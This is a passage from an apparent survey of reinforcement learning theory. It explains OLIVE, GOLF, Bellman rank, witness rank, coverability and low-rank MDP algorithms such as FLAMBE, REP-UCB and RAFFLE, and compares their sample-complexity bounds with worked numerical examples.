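The noisy lock of Krishnamurthy and colleagues has rank at most 2, because it has only two hidden states per step. But it is not reactive, because the good and bad states look identical, so no function of the observation can correctly predict what the right actions will earn from both. In the tree version, the rank is A^(H−1), the number of states at the last step. A candidate that puts the good leaf in the wrong place has a positive error at the last step only if the roll-in policy leads to the state just above the predicted leaf, so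 the learner needs a separate roll-in policy for each of these states.

### How OLIVE works

Jiang and colleagues' algorithm is OLIVE, short for Optimism Led Iterative Value-function Elimination.

1. Record the first states of some episodes. For each candidate f, average its highest prediction over these states to get its predicted value V_f.
2. Choose the surviving candidate f with the highest predicted value, run π_f, and estimate Bₕ(f, π_f) for every step.
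3. If these errors add up to at most 5ε/8, return π_f.
4. Otherwise, pick a step h where the error is at least 5ε/(8H). Run π_f for more episodes, but take a uniformly random action at step h.
5. Use these episodes to estimate Bₕ(g, π_f) for every surviving candidate g, and eliminate those whose error is larger than a threshold φ in either direction. Return to step 2.

The candidates may select different actions at step h, so step 4 takes a random one. The estimate for g uses only the episodes where the random action matches the one π_g selects, and weights each by A, as in the contextual bandit.

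The stopping rule works because of the identity

V_f − V(π_f) = B₁(f, π_f) + … + B_H(f, π_f).

When π_f plays the whole episode and the errors at each step are added up, every prediction after the first cancels, leaving the first prediction minus the rewards. For example, if f predicts a value of 0.9 and its policy earns 0.5 over four steps, the errors add up to 0.4, so at least one of them is 0.1 or more. Because Q⋆ has no error, OLIVE probably never eliminates it, and the highest surviving prediction is not much below the optimal value. A policy that earns nearly as much as this prediction is therefore nearly optimal.

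Without optimism, the learner might choose a candidate that accurately predicts the reward of its own policy, even though that policy is poor. Suppose one action always gives reward 1 and another always gives reward 0. A candidate that predicts 0 for both and breaks the tie in favour of the second correctly predicts the reward of the action it chooses. Its average Bellman error is zero under every roll-in policy, so testing for average Bellman error cannot eliminate it.

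OLIVE can also work with a class that does not contain Q⋆, in which case it competes with the best greedy policy among the candidates whose average Bellman errors are all zero. The algorithm never uses f's predictions for actions that π_f would not take, so the learner can supply a policy class and a separate class of state-value functions. The sample complexity bound then depends on the sum of the logarithms of the two class sizes.

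### Why the rank limits the number of rounds

If OLIVE can measure errors exactly and sets φ to zero, then after each round that eliminates candidates at a given step h, every surviving candidate has zero error at h under that round's roll-in policy. The candidate's vector ξ is therefore orthogonal to the policy's vector ν.

The candidate f that starts the next round survived all earlier rounds, so ξ(f) is orthogonal to the ν of each of them. But f has a nonzero error under its own policy, so ξ(f) is not orthogonal to ν(π_f), and ν(π_f) therefore cannot be a linear combination of the earlier vectors. Each round thus adds a linearly independent vector in an M-dimensional space, which limits each of the H steps to M rounds. OLIVE therefore stops after at most M·H elimination rounds, regardless of the number of candidates.

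With noisy estimates, small errors below the threshold can add up across directions. Jiang and colleagues therefore bound the number of rounds with a volume argument like the one used to analyze the ellipsoid method in linear programming. Each round confines the surviving functions' vectors to a narrow slab and shrinks the volume of the region containing them to at most 3/5 of its previous value. The region can't become arbitrarily small, so the number of rounds at each step is at most M times a logarithmic factor. The argument requires the error that triggers a round to be at least 6√M times the elimination threshold, so OLIVE sets this threshold to φ = ε/(12H√M).

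For ten hidden states, 20 steps and ε = 0.1, exact measurements would give at most 200 rounds. The noisy version allows about 3,900.

### The OLIVE bound factor by factor

Up to logarithmic factors, OLIVE needs

M²·H³·A·log(|F|/δ) / ε²

trajectories. There are about M·H rounds, and the elimination data for one round take about M·H²·A·log(|F|/δ)/ε² trajectories. The factor H² arises because H small errors may add up to ε, so the learner has to measure each one to within a fraction of ε/H. The √M in the threshold contributes the second factor of M, since halving the measurement error takes four times as much data. The factor A is the importance weight for the one random action, as in PSDP, and the logarithm comes from the usual union bound.

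The constants in OLIVE's bound are large. For ten hidden states, two actions, 20 steps, a million candidates, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the theorem's sample sizes add up to about 4·10¹⁴ trajectories, while random play needs 1.47·10¹⁰ to compare the million greedy policies. OLIVE's figure drops below random play's only once the horizon reaches 38 steps. At 100 steps, OLIVE's figure is about 6·10¹⁶ and random play's is 1.8·10³⁴.

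For one-step problems, M and H are both 1, and the bound reduces to the optimal rate for contextual bandits. For longer episodes, Jiang and colleagues prove a lower bound of order M·A·H/ε² in small environments with M states per step. Their example contains about M·H separate bandit problems, and each episode reaches at most one of them. The sample complexity must therefore grow at least linearly in M, A and H, but this lower bound does not show that the remaining factor of M·H²·log|F| is necessary.

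The guarantee is sensitive to errors in the class. If the best candidate has average Bellman errors of up to θ instead of zero, a modified version of OLIVE may lose a further 8H√M·θ. With ten hidden states and 20 steps, this extra loss can reach about 0.5 when θ = 0.001, which is half the range of possible values.

OLIVE is also impractical to run for large classes. Its basic form goes through all the candidates one by one, which Jiang and colleagues call its biggest drawback. *Bellman Eluder Dimension* (Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi, 2021) cites a later proof that choosing the most optimistic remaining candidate is NP-hard in the worst case.

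### Removing the explicit factor A

Jin and colleagues also analyse a "Q-type" version of OLIVE, in which the roll-in policy chooses the action at step h too; they call the original "V-type". In the Q-type version, the learner compares each candidate's prediction for the action taken with the reward plus that candidate's highest prediction for the next state. It can test the whole class on one batch of episodes without reweighting, which removes the factor A from the bound.

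The Q-type and V-type ranks can differ greatly. In a small environment, the Q-type vector ν(π) has an entry for each state-action pair instead of each state, so the bound on the rank rises from S to S·A, which brings back a dependence on the number of actions. Linear value functions can have a small Q-type rank for any number of actions, but their V-type rank may be arbitrarily large. Reactive problems have a small V-type rank but may have a large Q-type rank.

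Learning can be fast even when the rank is large. Suppose all m actions always give zero reward, and the class contains the correct function and m false ones. False function i predicts a reward of 1 for action i and 1/2 for every other action. The Q-type rank is m, yet a single trial of any action rules out all the false functions.

This example is a slight variant of one that Jin and colleagues use to motivate a tighter measure, the Bellman-eluder dimension. This dimension is the length of the longest sequence of roll-in policies in which each policy can expose a candidate that the earlier ones could not. For some fixed tolerance of at least ε, each policy must give some candidate an error above the tolerance, while the squares of that candidate's errors under the earlier policies sum to at most the tolerance squared. In the example, the dimension is at most 5 for any m. In general, it is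 no larger than the Bellman rank, up to a logarithmic factor, and OLIVE's bound holds with it in place of M.

### Bellman completeness and GOLF

Jin and colleagues' second algorithm, GOLF (Global Optimism based on Local Fitting), needs fewer samples but relies on a stronger assumption, Bellman completeness. The backup of a candidate f's predictions for step h+1 is the right-hand side of the Bellman optimality equation with f in place of Q⋆. A class is Bellman complete if it contains the backup of each of its functions. Completeness implies realizability, because backing up the zero function H times from the end of the episode produces Q⋆.

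Completeness solves the problem that chance causes for squared errors. GOLF uses the reward plus f's highest prediction for the next state as a label, and computes the squared loss of f's prediction at step h on these labels. It then compares this loss with the lowest loss that any function in the class achieves on the same labels. The backup is the best possible fit, and completeness ensures that the class contains it. Chance variation in the next state adds about the same amount to both losses, so it cancels in the comparison. In the earlier example of an action that leads to a state worth 0 or 1, Q⋆ has a squared loss of 1/4, but no other prediction does better, so GOLF keeps Q⋆.

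In each episode, GOLF runs the greedy policy of the most optimistic candidate whose excess loss is small at every step, and adds the trajectory to its data. At the end, it returns a policy chosen at random from those it has played. GOLF tests each candidate on data from all past episodes, whereas OLIVE collects fresh data in every round. Reusing data makes GOLF's sample complexity linear rather than quadratic in the dimension and reduces it by a factor of H.

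For linear functions of d features that satisfy completeness, the Bellman-eluder dimension and the log class size are both of order d, ignoring logarithmic factors. GOLF then needs on the order of H²·d²/ε² trajectories, regardless of the number of actions.

Completeness is harder to ensure than realizability because adding functions to a class can make it incomplete. A class that contains only Q⋆ is complete, because Q⋆ is its own backup. If an incorrect candidate is added, the class must also contain that candidate's backup, the backup of that backup, and so on, to remain complete. The learner can instead use a second class that contains the backups, and the bound then depends on the combined size of both classes.

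### Coverability

Bellman rank and the Bellman-eluder dimension can both be arbitrarily large for reasons unrelated to the task, as Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*. This can happen, for example, when a robot's camera also shows passing traffic, which is part of the state but is not affected by the robot's actions.

The coverability coefficient C stays small in this example. Here, C is the best concentrability that any distribution can achieve for the greedy policies of the class. Xie and colleagues prove that C is at most S·A, where S counts only the states that the robot controls. They also prove that GOLF succeeds whenever C is small and the class is complete, even if the distribution that achieves C is unknown.

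The proof bounds how often GOLF visits unfamiliar state-action pairs. Let μ be the best distribution for step h, and call a pair (s, a) unfamiliar until the policies played so far have visited it C·μ(s, a) times in expectation. No policy visits the pair with probability greater than C·μ(s, a), so the expected number of visits while it is unfamiliar is at most 2C·μ(s, a). Summing over all pairs gives at most 2C expected visits to unfamiliar pairs at each step h, regardless of the number of states. Once a pair is familiar, the past data include enough visits to it that a small squared error on those data limits the error under the next policy. This part of the argument needs squared errors because positive and negative errors could cancel in an average.

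Coverage of the optimal policy alone would not be enough. A distribution that covers the optimal policy always exists, even in a combination lock, because the policy's own distribution covers it.

For the robot, completeness remains a serious restriction. Xie and colleagues call their result a "luckiness" guarantee because they know of no general way to construct a complete class for such environments. They left open whether realizability could replace completeness. SimGolf makes this replacement, but it requires local resets.

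The table gives the bounds for OLIVE and GOLF. Each bound is log|F|/ε² times the factor in the third column, up to logarithmic factors. M is the V-type Bellman rank, and d is the Bellman-eluder dimension of the type named in the row.

| Algorithm | Assumption on the class | Factor | Where the action count enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLIVE, V-type | Realizable | M²·H³·A | Explicit factor |
| OLIVE, Q-type | Realizable | d²·H³ | Only through d |
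| GOLF, V-type | Complete | d·H³·A | Explicit factor |
| GOLF, Q-type | Complete | d·H² | Only through d |
| GOLF, coverability | Complete | C·H² | Only through C |

V-type GOLF has an extra factor of H because each round takes H episodes, one for each step at which it tries a random action. The coverability bound depends on the number of actions implicitly through C, which equals A in a contextual bandit.

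### Linear value functions

The tree version of the lock requires a class with one candidate for each leaf. This leaves open whether realizability is enough for simpler classes, such as linear functions. Suppose the learner knows d features of every state-action pair, and Q⋆ is a weighted sum of these features with unknown weights. The logarithm of the covering number is then of order d, up to logarithmic factors, and the corresponding supervised problem would be easy.

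Reinforcement learning can still be exponentially hard for a learner that has a simulator. In *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (2020), Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári proved a lower bound that is exponential in d or H, whichever is smaller.

Online learning can take exponentially many trajectories even when the best action is better than every other action by at least 1/24, as Wang and colleagues showed in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (2021). The difficulty therefore can't be explained by small gaps between actions, which would make the best action hard to identify in any setting. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) recovers both results from the decision-estimation coefficient.

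In Wang and colleagues' construction, one of exponentially many actions is special. Each action has its own unit vector, and any two of these vectors are nearly orthogonal. An ordinary action usually ends the episode and occasionally leads to another state. The rewards make Q⋆ linear, with the special action's vector as the unknown weights. Before the last step, the rewards and transitions for ordinary actions do not depend on which action is special, so the learner has to either guess the special action or reach the last step without it, which has a probability that shrinks exponentially with H.

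Du, Kakade and colleagues (2021) show in *Bilinear Classes* that the problem becomes tractable if the optimal state value V⋆(s) = max Q⋆(s, a) is also linear in known features. When only Q⋆ is linear, the predicted value of the next state is a maximum over several linear functions, so its average depends on the whole distribution of next states. When V⋆ is linear too, the average Bellman error depends only on the average features of the current state-action pair and of the next state, so the rank is at most the total number of features.

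A bilinear class generalises this structure. It requires two d-dimensional vectors, one for the candidate and one for the roll-in policy, whose inner product bounds the candidate's Bellman error under its own policy. The learner also needs a statistic that estimates this inner product for all candidates from the same data. This statistic can differ from the Bellman error, so the framework also covers classes of environment models, including those with low witness rank, the model-based counterpart of Bellman rank.

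Du and colleagues assume realizability but not completeness. For a finite class F, which may also be a class of models, their bound is of order d²·H⁷·log|F|/ε² when the reward at each step is at most 1. If the total reward is at most 1, the range of values is smaller by a factor of H, and the same proof gives d²·H⁵·log|F|/ε². The factor H⁵ falls to H⁴ if the roll-in policy chooses all the actions, because each episode then supplies data for every step. If the statistic requires a random action at step h, the importance weight makes the bound depend explicitly on A again.

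## Model classes: witness rank and the separation from model-free methods

OLIVE tests a candidate only through the values it predicts. A candidate model also gives the probability of every possible next state and reward, so a learner with a model class can test its candidates in many more ways. In *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2018) built an algorithm that uses these extra tests. They also proved that in some environments a learner needs exponentially fewer trajectories with a model class than with the value functions and policies that class induces. They limit total reward to 1, so their bounds need no conversion.

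### Witnessed model misfit

Suppose a candidate model predicts that an action leads to a red room, but the action leads to a blue one. If the model's value function assigns 1/2 to both rooms, its average Bellman error can be zero, so OLIVE may not eliminate it. A test function that equals 1 in the red room and 0 in the blue one reveals the mistake, because the model predicts an average of 1 and the learner observes 0.

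Sun and colleagues call the largest gap of this sort the witnessed model misfit. For a model m, a roll-in policy π and a class G of test functions, it is

Dₕ(m, π) = max E[ g(sₕ, aₕ, r̂, ŝ) − g(sₕ, aₕ, rₕ, sₕ₊₁) ]

where the maximum is over the functions g in G. The roll-in policy chooses the first h−1 actions, and m's optimal policy chooses aₕ. The reward r̂ and next state ŝ come from the model m, while rₕ and sₕ₊₁ come from the real environment. The true model has zero misfit under every roll-in policy.

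If G contains every function with values between −1 and 1, the misfit is twice the average total variation distance between the predicted and real outcomes. If the only test function is the reward plus m's own value for the next state, the misfit is the average Bellman error. Sun and colleagues require G to be rich enough that the misfit is never smaller than the average Bellman error. A model can still have a large misfit and no Bellman error, like the one that confuses the two rooms.

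### The algorithm and witness rank

Like OLIVE, the algorithm proceeds in rounds. In each round it runs the optimal policy of the most optimistic surviving model, and returns that policy if its average total reward is within ε/2 of the model's prediction. Otherwise it collects more episodes, taking a random action at a step h where the model's Bellman error is large. Unlike OLIVE, it uses these episodes to estimate the misfit of every surviving model, and discards those whose misfit exceeds a threshold.

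The number of rounds depends on the witness rank W. For each step, W is defined using matrices with one row for each roll-in policy and one column for each model under test. Every entry must be at least κ times the average Bellman error and at most the misfit for that policy and model, where κ is between 0 and 1. The smallest rank such a matrix can have is computed for each step, and W is the largest of these values.

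Surviving models have small misfits under all past roll-in policies, so by the upper bound their entries in those rows are small. The model that starts a new round has a large Bellman error under its own policy, so by the lower bound its entry there is at least κ times that error. These two facts are enough for the volume argument used for OLIVE, which again limits the number of rounds to about W·H.

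The matrix of Bellman errors itself satisfies the condition, so the witness rank is never larger than the Bellman rank. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) calls the two ranks incomparable, but only the sample complexity bounds are incomparable, since they contain different logarithms.

Up to logarithmic factors, the algorithm needs

W²·H³·A·log(|M|·|G|/δ) / (κ²ε²)

trajectories, where |M| is the number of models. For κ = 1, this is OLIVE's bound with the witness rank in place of the Bellman rank and log(|M|·|G|) in place of log|F|.

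Sun and colleagues can also remove the number of test functions, |G|, from the bound. Before collecting any data, the learner takes every triple of models and finds, for each step, the test function that best separates two of them under the third one's policy. This gives at most 2H·|M|³ functions. Because the true model is in the class, for every false model these include one that attains the maximum misfit. The learner can therefore ignore the rest of G, and log|M| replaces log(|M|·|G|), up to a constant factor and a logarithm of H.

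Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Model-based RL with Optimistic Posterior Sampling*, improved the bound to

W·H²·A·log|M| / (κ²ε²).

Their learner draws a model at random in each episode, favouring models that give the past data a high likelihood and predict a high value. It needs no explicit test functions, and it reuses all past data instead of collecting a new batch in every round. The bound in *Optimistic MLE* (2022) is also linear in the witness rank, but it has A² in place of A and an unspecified power of H.

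Some restriction, such as a bound on the rank, is necessary because the tree version of the combination lock is exponentially hard even with a realizable model class.

### Factored environments

In a factored environment, the state consists of several variables, and each variable's next value depends only on the action and the current values of a few variables, called its parents. For example, a building might have 20 rooms, each of which is cold, cool, warm or hot. If a room's next temperature depends only on its current temperature and on which of two heating programs is running, each variable has one parent, itself. The building has 4²⁰ states, about a trillion, but 160 probability distributions, one for each combination of room, temperature and program, describe a step completely.

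Sun and colleagues measure the misfit of each variable separately and add the results. A roll-in policy affects this sum only through how often each room has each temperature, so the witness rank is at most 160. This bound requires the action at step h to be uniformly random, because a model's optimal policy may depend on all the variables together. Choosing the action this way reduces κ to 1/A.

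For the class of all factored environments with known parents and a known reward function, the bound is of order

d²·L³·H·A² / ε²

trajectories, up to logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of variables and L is the number of probabilities in the model, counted over all steps. With 20 rooms, 22 steps and ε = 0.1, L is 14,080 and the formula gives about 10¹⁹. This is polynomial in every quantity, unlike the number of states, but far too large to be practical.

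### What a model-free learner cannot see

"Model-free" usually refers to what an algorithm stores. In 2026, Chen and colleagues still call an algorithm model-free if it needs much less memory than a full model. Sun and colleagues instead base their definition on information, because memory alone doesn't determine what a learner can infer from a state. Their model-free learner sees a state s only through the values f(s, a) for every candidate function f and action a. The candidates may be value functions, policies or both. The definition covers OLIVE and Q-learning. It also covers policy-gradient methods, because the learner can estimate a gradient by comparing candidates with slightly different parameters.

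A small example shows what information this can hide. There are two actions, L and R, and two state variables, which start blank and can become L, R or X. The learner's first action fills in the first variable, and its second action fills in the second. At the third step the learner has no choice, and each variable that differs from the corresponding entry of a hidden sequence changes to X. The fourth step gives a reward of 1 if neither variable is X, and 0 otherwise.

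The class contains four models, one for each possible hidden sequence. If the hidden sequence is LR, the possible episodes end as follows:

| Actions | Final state | Values of the four candidates in that state |
|---|---|---|
| L, R | (L, R) | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| L, L | (L, X) | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| R, R | (X, R) | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| R, L | (X, X) | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

A learner that observes the state can identify the hidden sequence after one episode, because each X marks a wrong action. The model-free learner observes only the last column. All four models give the same reward for the same final state, so their value functions agree there. The values show only whether the whole sequence was right.

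Earlier states don't help the learner either. After the action L, the value function for LL assigns 1 to a second L, and the value function for LR assigns 1 to R, whichever sequence is hidden. These values depend on the learner's own actions and contain no information about the environment.

The general construction has H−2 variables, each with four values and one parent, and 2^(H−2) models. To prove the lower bound, Sun and colleagues compare it with an ordinary combination lock where every failed attempt ends in the same state, in which all variables equal X. The candidate values are identical in the two environments after any sequence of actions, so a model-free learner behaves identically in both and needs as many trajectories as it does for the lock. If the number of trajectories the learner uses grows more slowly than 2^H, then for long horizons, in some environment in the family, it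 returns a policy whose value is more than 1/2 below the optimum with probability at least 1/3.

With 20 variables, the model-free learner needs about 524,000 attempts on average to find the right sequence, while a learner that sees the state identifies the model in one episode. The separation therefore doesn't depend on the general bound for factored environments, which would give 10¹⁹ trajectories here.

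The 1,048,576 models induce exactly as many value functions, so the size of the class does not explain the difference, but the ranks do differ. The Bellman rank is 2²⁰ − 1, because a false value function has a Bellman error only when the learner plays that candidate's sequence or the correct one. A false model, however, predicts the wrong final state after every sequence of actions. If G contains all functions between −1 and 1, the model's misfit is the same under every roll-in policy, and the witness rank is 1.

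### How a richer class escapes the lower bound

The lower bound depends on which functions the learner may evaluate. Sun and colleagues show this by adding reward functions to the same example. Each added function gives a reward of 1 unless a particular variable has a particular value, such as X. The values of these functions in the final state reveal every variable, so a model-free learner can also find the hidden sequence from one episode. With 20 variables, the number of models grows by a factor of 61, which raises its logarithm only from 13.9 to 18.0, but the number of trajectories the model-free learner needs falls from hundreds of thousands to a handful.

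Sun and colleagues argue that the smaller class is the natural one for a comparison because it is the smallest that contains the optimal value function and policy of every environment in the family. In practice, learners usually start with much richer classes. If a class of neural networks can distinguish any two states, its values identify the state, so the definition of model-free doesn't restrict the algorithm at all. The theorem is therefore weak evidence about deep Q-learning, where the network takes the raw image as input. It shows that a realizable class of value functions can omit the information that makes an environment easy to learn.

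Sun and colleagues do not rule out model-free methods that rely on stronger conditions than realizability. Bellman completeness alone is not enough, because the class in the example already satisfies it. The candidates agree on every transition before the last, and backing up their common final values through that last transition gives the true value function.

The separation disappears in small environments, because the class of all value functions on a finite set of states includes, for each state, a function that equals 1 there and 0 elsewhere, so the values always identify the state. Standard Q-learning with a generative model needs more samples than the best model-based methods by only one factor of the horizon, and variance reduction can close this gap, as *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes.

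### When the larger logarithm outweighs the smaller rank

A realizable model class has to contain a correct description of everything the learner observes, including things that don't affect the reward. In the earlier example of the robot whose camera also shows passing traffic, suppose the learner considers 1,000 rules for how actions move the robot and 2^100,000 rules for how the traffic moves, and each model combines one rule of each type. Because the traffic doesn't affect the rewards, the models induce at most 1,000 value functions. The natural logarithm of the class size is then at most 6.9 for the value functions and about 69,322 for the models.

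The table compares the two bounds for 20 steps, two actions, ε = 0.1, κ = 1 and an assumed Bellman rank of 10. It omits constants, δ and the test functions.

| Algorithm | Rank | Log class size | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLIVE | 10 | 6.9 | 1.1 billion |
| Sun and colleagues, W = 5 | 5 | 69,322 | 2.8 trillion |
| Sun and colleagues, W = 1 | 1 | 69,322 | 111 billion |

Halving the rank reduces the bound by a factor of four, but the larger logarithm increases it by a factor of about 10,000. Even with a witness rank of 1, the model-based bound would be 100 times larger than OLIVE's.

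A learner that already has the model class can avoid this cost by planning in every model and running OLIVE on the resulting value functions, so it can always use the smaller of the two bounds. Finding a class that contains the true model is harder. OLIVE would work with the 1,000 value functions even if none of the traffic rules were correct.

The same difference appears in low-rank environments. *Model-free Representation Learning and Exploration in Low-rank MDPs* (Modi, Chen and colleagues, 2021) lists bounds for OLIVE and for the model-based algorithm of Sun and colleagues, with the same powers of the rank, the horizon and the number of actions. OLIVE's bound depends on class size only through the logarithm of the number of candidate features for the current state and action, while the model-based bound also includes the candidate features for the next state.

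Models can also be much simpler to write down than value functions. *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) gives an example where the state is a string of bits, each action flips two of them, and only the all-zero string gives a reward. A small circuit of fixed depth can compute the transitions and rewards, but the optimal value depends on whether the number of ones is even, which no circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size can compute.

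This is compatible with the fact that a model class never induces more value functions than it has models. Listing the induced functions requires planning in every model, and someone who instead chooses a class of value functions directly, such as all networks of a certain size, may need a far larger class to include the right one. Zhu and colleagues also fitted networks to several simulated robot tasks and found consistently smaller errors for the transitions and rewards than for the optimal value function.

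## Low-rank environments with unknown features and the factor for actions

OLIVE and its model-based counterpart need relatively few samples, but they must search the whole class in every round. In low-rank environments, a learner can replace this search with ordinary maximum-likelihood fitting. The bounds for such learners grow faster with the number of actions, which raises the question of how much of that growth is unavoidable.

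### Low-rank and block environments

An environment is low-rank if every transition probability is an inner product of two vectors with d entries:

P(s′ | s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), μ(s′)⟩.

The feature map φ describes the current state and action, and μ describes the next state. Both may differ from step to step. In the simplest case, φ(s, a) lists the probability of each of d hidden factors given s and a, and μ(s′) lists the probability of s′ under each factor. In a block environment, each observation can come from only one hidden state, so the hidden states serve as the factors and d is at most the number of hidden states.

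Low-rank environments are much more general than block environments. *FLAMBE* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2020) constructs rank-2 environments with arbitrarily many states in which a block description needs a separate hidden state for every state. The entries of φ and μ may also be negative, as long as their inner products are not, so some environments with rank of order n² need a number of hidden factors at least exponential in n.

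The learner starts with finite classes Φ and Ψ that contain the unknown φ and μ, respectively. Each pair of candidates is a model, so the log class size is log(|Φ||Ψ|).

Low rank is of little use without such classes. The FLAMBE paper gives another example, in which an episode starts in one of M equally likely states, and one of two actions leads to a reward of 1 while the other leads to 0. The rank is 2 because there are only two next states. After M/2 episodes, at least half of the first states remain unseen, and the learner can only guess the correct action in them. In the worst case, its policy is at least 1/8 below the optimum with probability at least 1/8. Each of the 2^M possible lists of correct actions corresponds to a different feature map, so the log class size is about 0.69·M. The number of episodes must therefore grow at least in proportion to the log class size.

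### FLAMBE and REP-UCB

FLAMBE (Feature Learning And Model-Based Exploration) fits a model by choosing the φ and μ that maximize the likelihood of the recorded transitions. After n transitions, the model's mean squared error in total variation is of order log(|Φ||Ψ|n/δ)/n on the distribution that produced the data. The log class size enters the bounds through this error term. The model may still be badly wrong in states that the data rarely include, so the learner also has to explore.

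FLAMBE explores without looking at rewards. In each round it runs an exploratory policy up to some step, takes one uniformly random action and records the next state. After refitting the model, it plans inside it for coverage: it searches for a policy whose features point in directions that its earlier policies have missed, adds this policy to a mixture, and repeats until no policy reaches a new direction. Agarwal and colleagues prove that

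H²²·A⁹·d⁷·log(|Φ||Ψ|/δ) / ε¹⁰

trajectories give a model whose error at each single step is at most ε under every policy. Errors at H steps can add up, so a policy within ε of the best requires a model error of order ε/H, which multiplies the bound by a further H¹⁰. If the candidates all describe hidden factors by their probabilities, a simpler version needs only H¹¹·A⁵·d⁵·log(|Φ||Ψ|/δ)/ε³ trajectories for the same model error, where d is now the number of factors.

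A year later, Uehara, Zhang and Sun (2021), in *Representation Learning for Online and Offline RL in Low-rank MDPs*, brought the power of 1/ε down from ten to two. Their algorithm, REP-UCB, pursues reward and explores at the same time. Each round has four steps:

1. Follow the current policy up to a random step, take two uniformly random actions, and record both transitions.
2. Fit φ̂ and μ̂ to all transitions so far by maximum likelihood.
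3. Add to the reward a bonus of α·√(φ̂ᵀΣ⁻¹φ̂), capped at 2. Here Σ is the sum of φ̂φ̂ᵀ over past data plus a multiple of the identity matrix.
4. Plan in the fitted model for the reward plus the bonus, and use the resulting policy in the next round.

The matrix Σ measures how well past data cover each direction. Suppose φ̂(s, a) has a single 1, marking the hidden state that the action leads to, and the data contain n transitions to that state. The bonus is about α/√n, so it shrinks as the learner collects more of these transitions.

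In simpler settings, such a bonus exceeds the model's error for every state and action. Here the fitted and true models do not share features, and the fitted features change in every round, so no such guarantee is possible. Uehara and colleagues prove instead that the bonuses outweigh the errors on average over whole episodes in the fitted model, up to a small term. Their setting has discounted rewards with a total of at most 1. With H in place of the effective horizon 1/(1−γ), the bound is of order

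H⁵·d⁴·A²·log(|Φ||Ψ|/δ) / ε².

Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Sample Complexity for Reward-free Reinforcement Learning under Low-rank MDPs*, return to exploration without rewards. Their algorithm, RAFFLE, plans for the bonus alone and stops once even the best policy can collect only a small total bonus. The same data then serve for any reward function. By capping the total bonus at 1, they reduce the power of H, and their bound is

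H³·d²·A·(d² + A)·log²(|Φ||Ψ|/δ) / ε²

up to other logarithmic factors. The square on the logarithm appears only in their appendix. REP-UCB's very similar analysis has the first power, so the square is probably not essential.

### Where the random action enters

As in OLIVE, a single set of data collected with random actions can be used for policies that choose different actions. Suppose the fitted model has an error of 0.5 for one of ten actions and no error for the rest. Its mean squared error is 0.025 under a uniformly random action, but 0.25 under a policy that always takes the bad one. In general, the mean squared error at one step under any policy is at most A times the error under a uniformly random action, where A is the number of actions.

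One such factor suffices instead of A^H because a policy affects the distribution of the next state only through the average of φ. Data that cover the d directions of φ therefore cover the states that any policy can reach.

The number of actions, A, enters the analysis of REP-UCB and RAFFLE twice. The bonus must outweigh the model's error for any action, which requires α² to be of order A + d². Bounding a policy's bonus by the average bonus under random actions introduces another factor of A. The product A·(A + d²) grows like A² once A exceeds d².

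### When the action factor is necessary

Cheng and colleagues prove that any algorithm needs on the order of H·d·A/ε² trajectories in some low-rank environment. The core of the proof is a one-step problem. In some state, one of A actions leads to a good state with probability 1/2 + 2ε, and each of the others does so with probability 1/2. The good state gives a reward of 1. This is a bandit problem with A arms, and finding the best arm takes on the order of A/ε² attempts.

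The full construction puts such choices at the leaves of a small tree with about d states and lets the learner decide when to enter the tree. Only one combination of time, leaf and action has the higher probability. There are on the order of H·d·A such combinations, and each episode tests one of them. The problem is hard only because the learner does not know the features φ. If it did, it could find the combination with the higher probability without playing, because that combination's feature vector differs from all the others at the leaves.

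This lower bound does not include the log of the class size, but the number of actions and the log class size multiply here as they do in the contextual bandit, where C contexts require on the order of A·C/ε² episodes. If every action in the bandit leads to one of two states, the rank is 2 and there are A^C candidate feature maps, so log|Φ| = C log A. The product A·log|Φ| is therefore necessary up to a factor of log A.

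The table shows how the bounds grow with the number of actions for d = 10, H = 20 and ε = 0.1. It leaves out constants and all logarithms, including the log class size.

| Actions | Lower bound | OLIVE | RAFFLE | REP-UCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200,000 | 800 million | 88 billion | 3.2·10¹⁴ |
| 100 | 2 million | 8 billion | 1.6 trillion | 3.2·10¹⁶ |
| 1,000 | 20 million | 80 billion | 88 trillion | 3.2·10¹⁸ |
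| 10,000 | 200 million | 800 billion | 8.1·10¹⁵ | 3.2·10²⁰ |

From the first row to the last, the lower bound and OLIVE's bound grow by a factor of 1,000, RAFFLE's by about 92,000 and REP-UCB's by a million. FLAMBE's would grow by a factor of 10²⁷. So a learner that can search its whole class needs a number of samples that grows only linearly with A. V-type GOLF's bound is also linear in A, and it is smaller than OLIVE's by a factor of d because linear functions of the candidate features form a complete class when the reward is known. The higher powers of A result from making the algorithms computationally tractable.

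### Known features and structured actions

If the learner knows φ, it has to cover only d directions, and GOLF's bound for linear functions applies. That bound is H²·d²/ε², or 4 million trajectories in every row of the table. Steier's bound for a more practical least-squares method is d³·H⁴/ε², or 16 billion trajectories.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that unknown features make the problem harder by at least a factor of A, the number of actions. Their bounds establish a gap only when A is large. With d = 10 and H = 20, their lower bound exceeds GOLF's upper bound when A is above 200, but it exceeds d³·H⁴/ε², the bound they use for the comparison, only when A is above 800,000.

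FLAMBE suggests that removing the factor of A when the features are unknown would probably require further assumptions on the class. *Non-Linear Reinforcement Learning in Large Action Spaces* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) makes one such assumption, that the Bellman error of each candidate value function at a given state is a linear function of a vector describing the action. The weights may depend on the state in any way. Every finite action set satisfies this with vectors of A entries, one for each action, so the assumption helps when far fewer entries are enough.

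Suppose a website shows a ranked list of five items chosen from 100, so there are about nine billion possible lists. If the value of a list is the sum of its items' values, each weighted by the probability that the user picks that item, then 100 numbers describe a list, or 500 if an item's value also depends on its position. A few more numbers describe how the list affects the user's next state.

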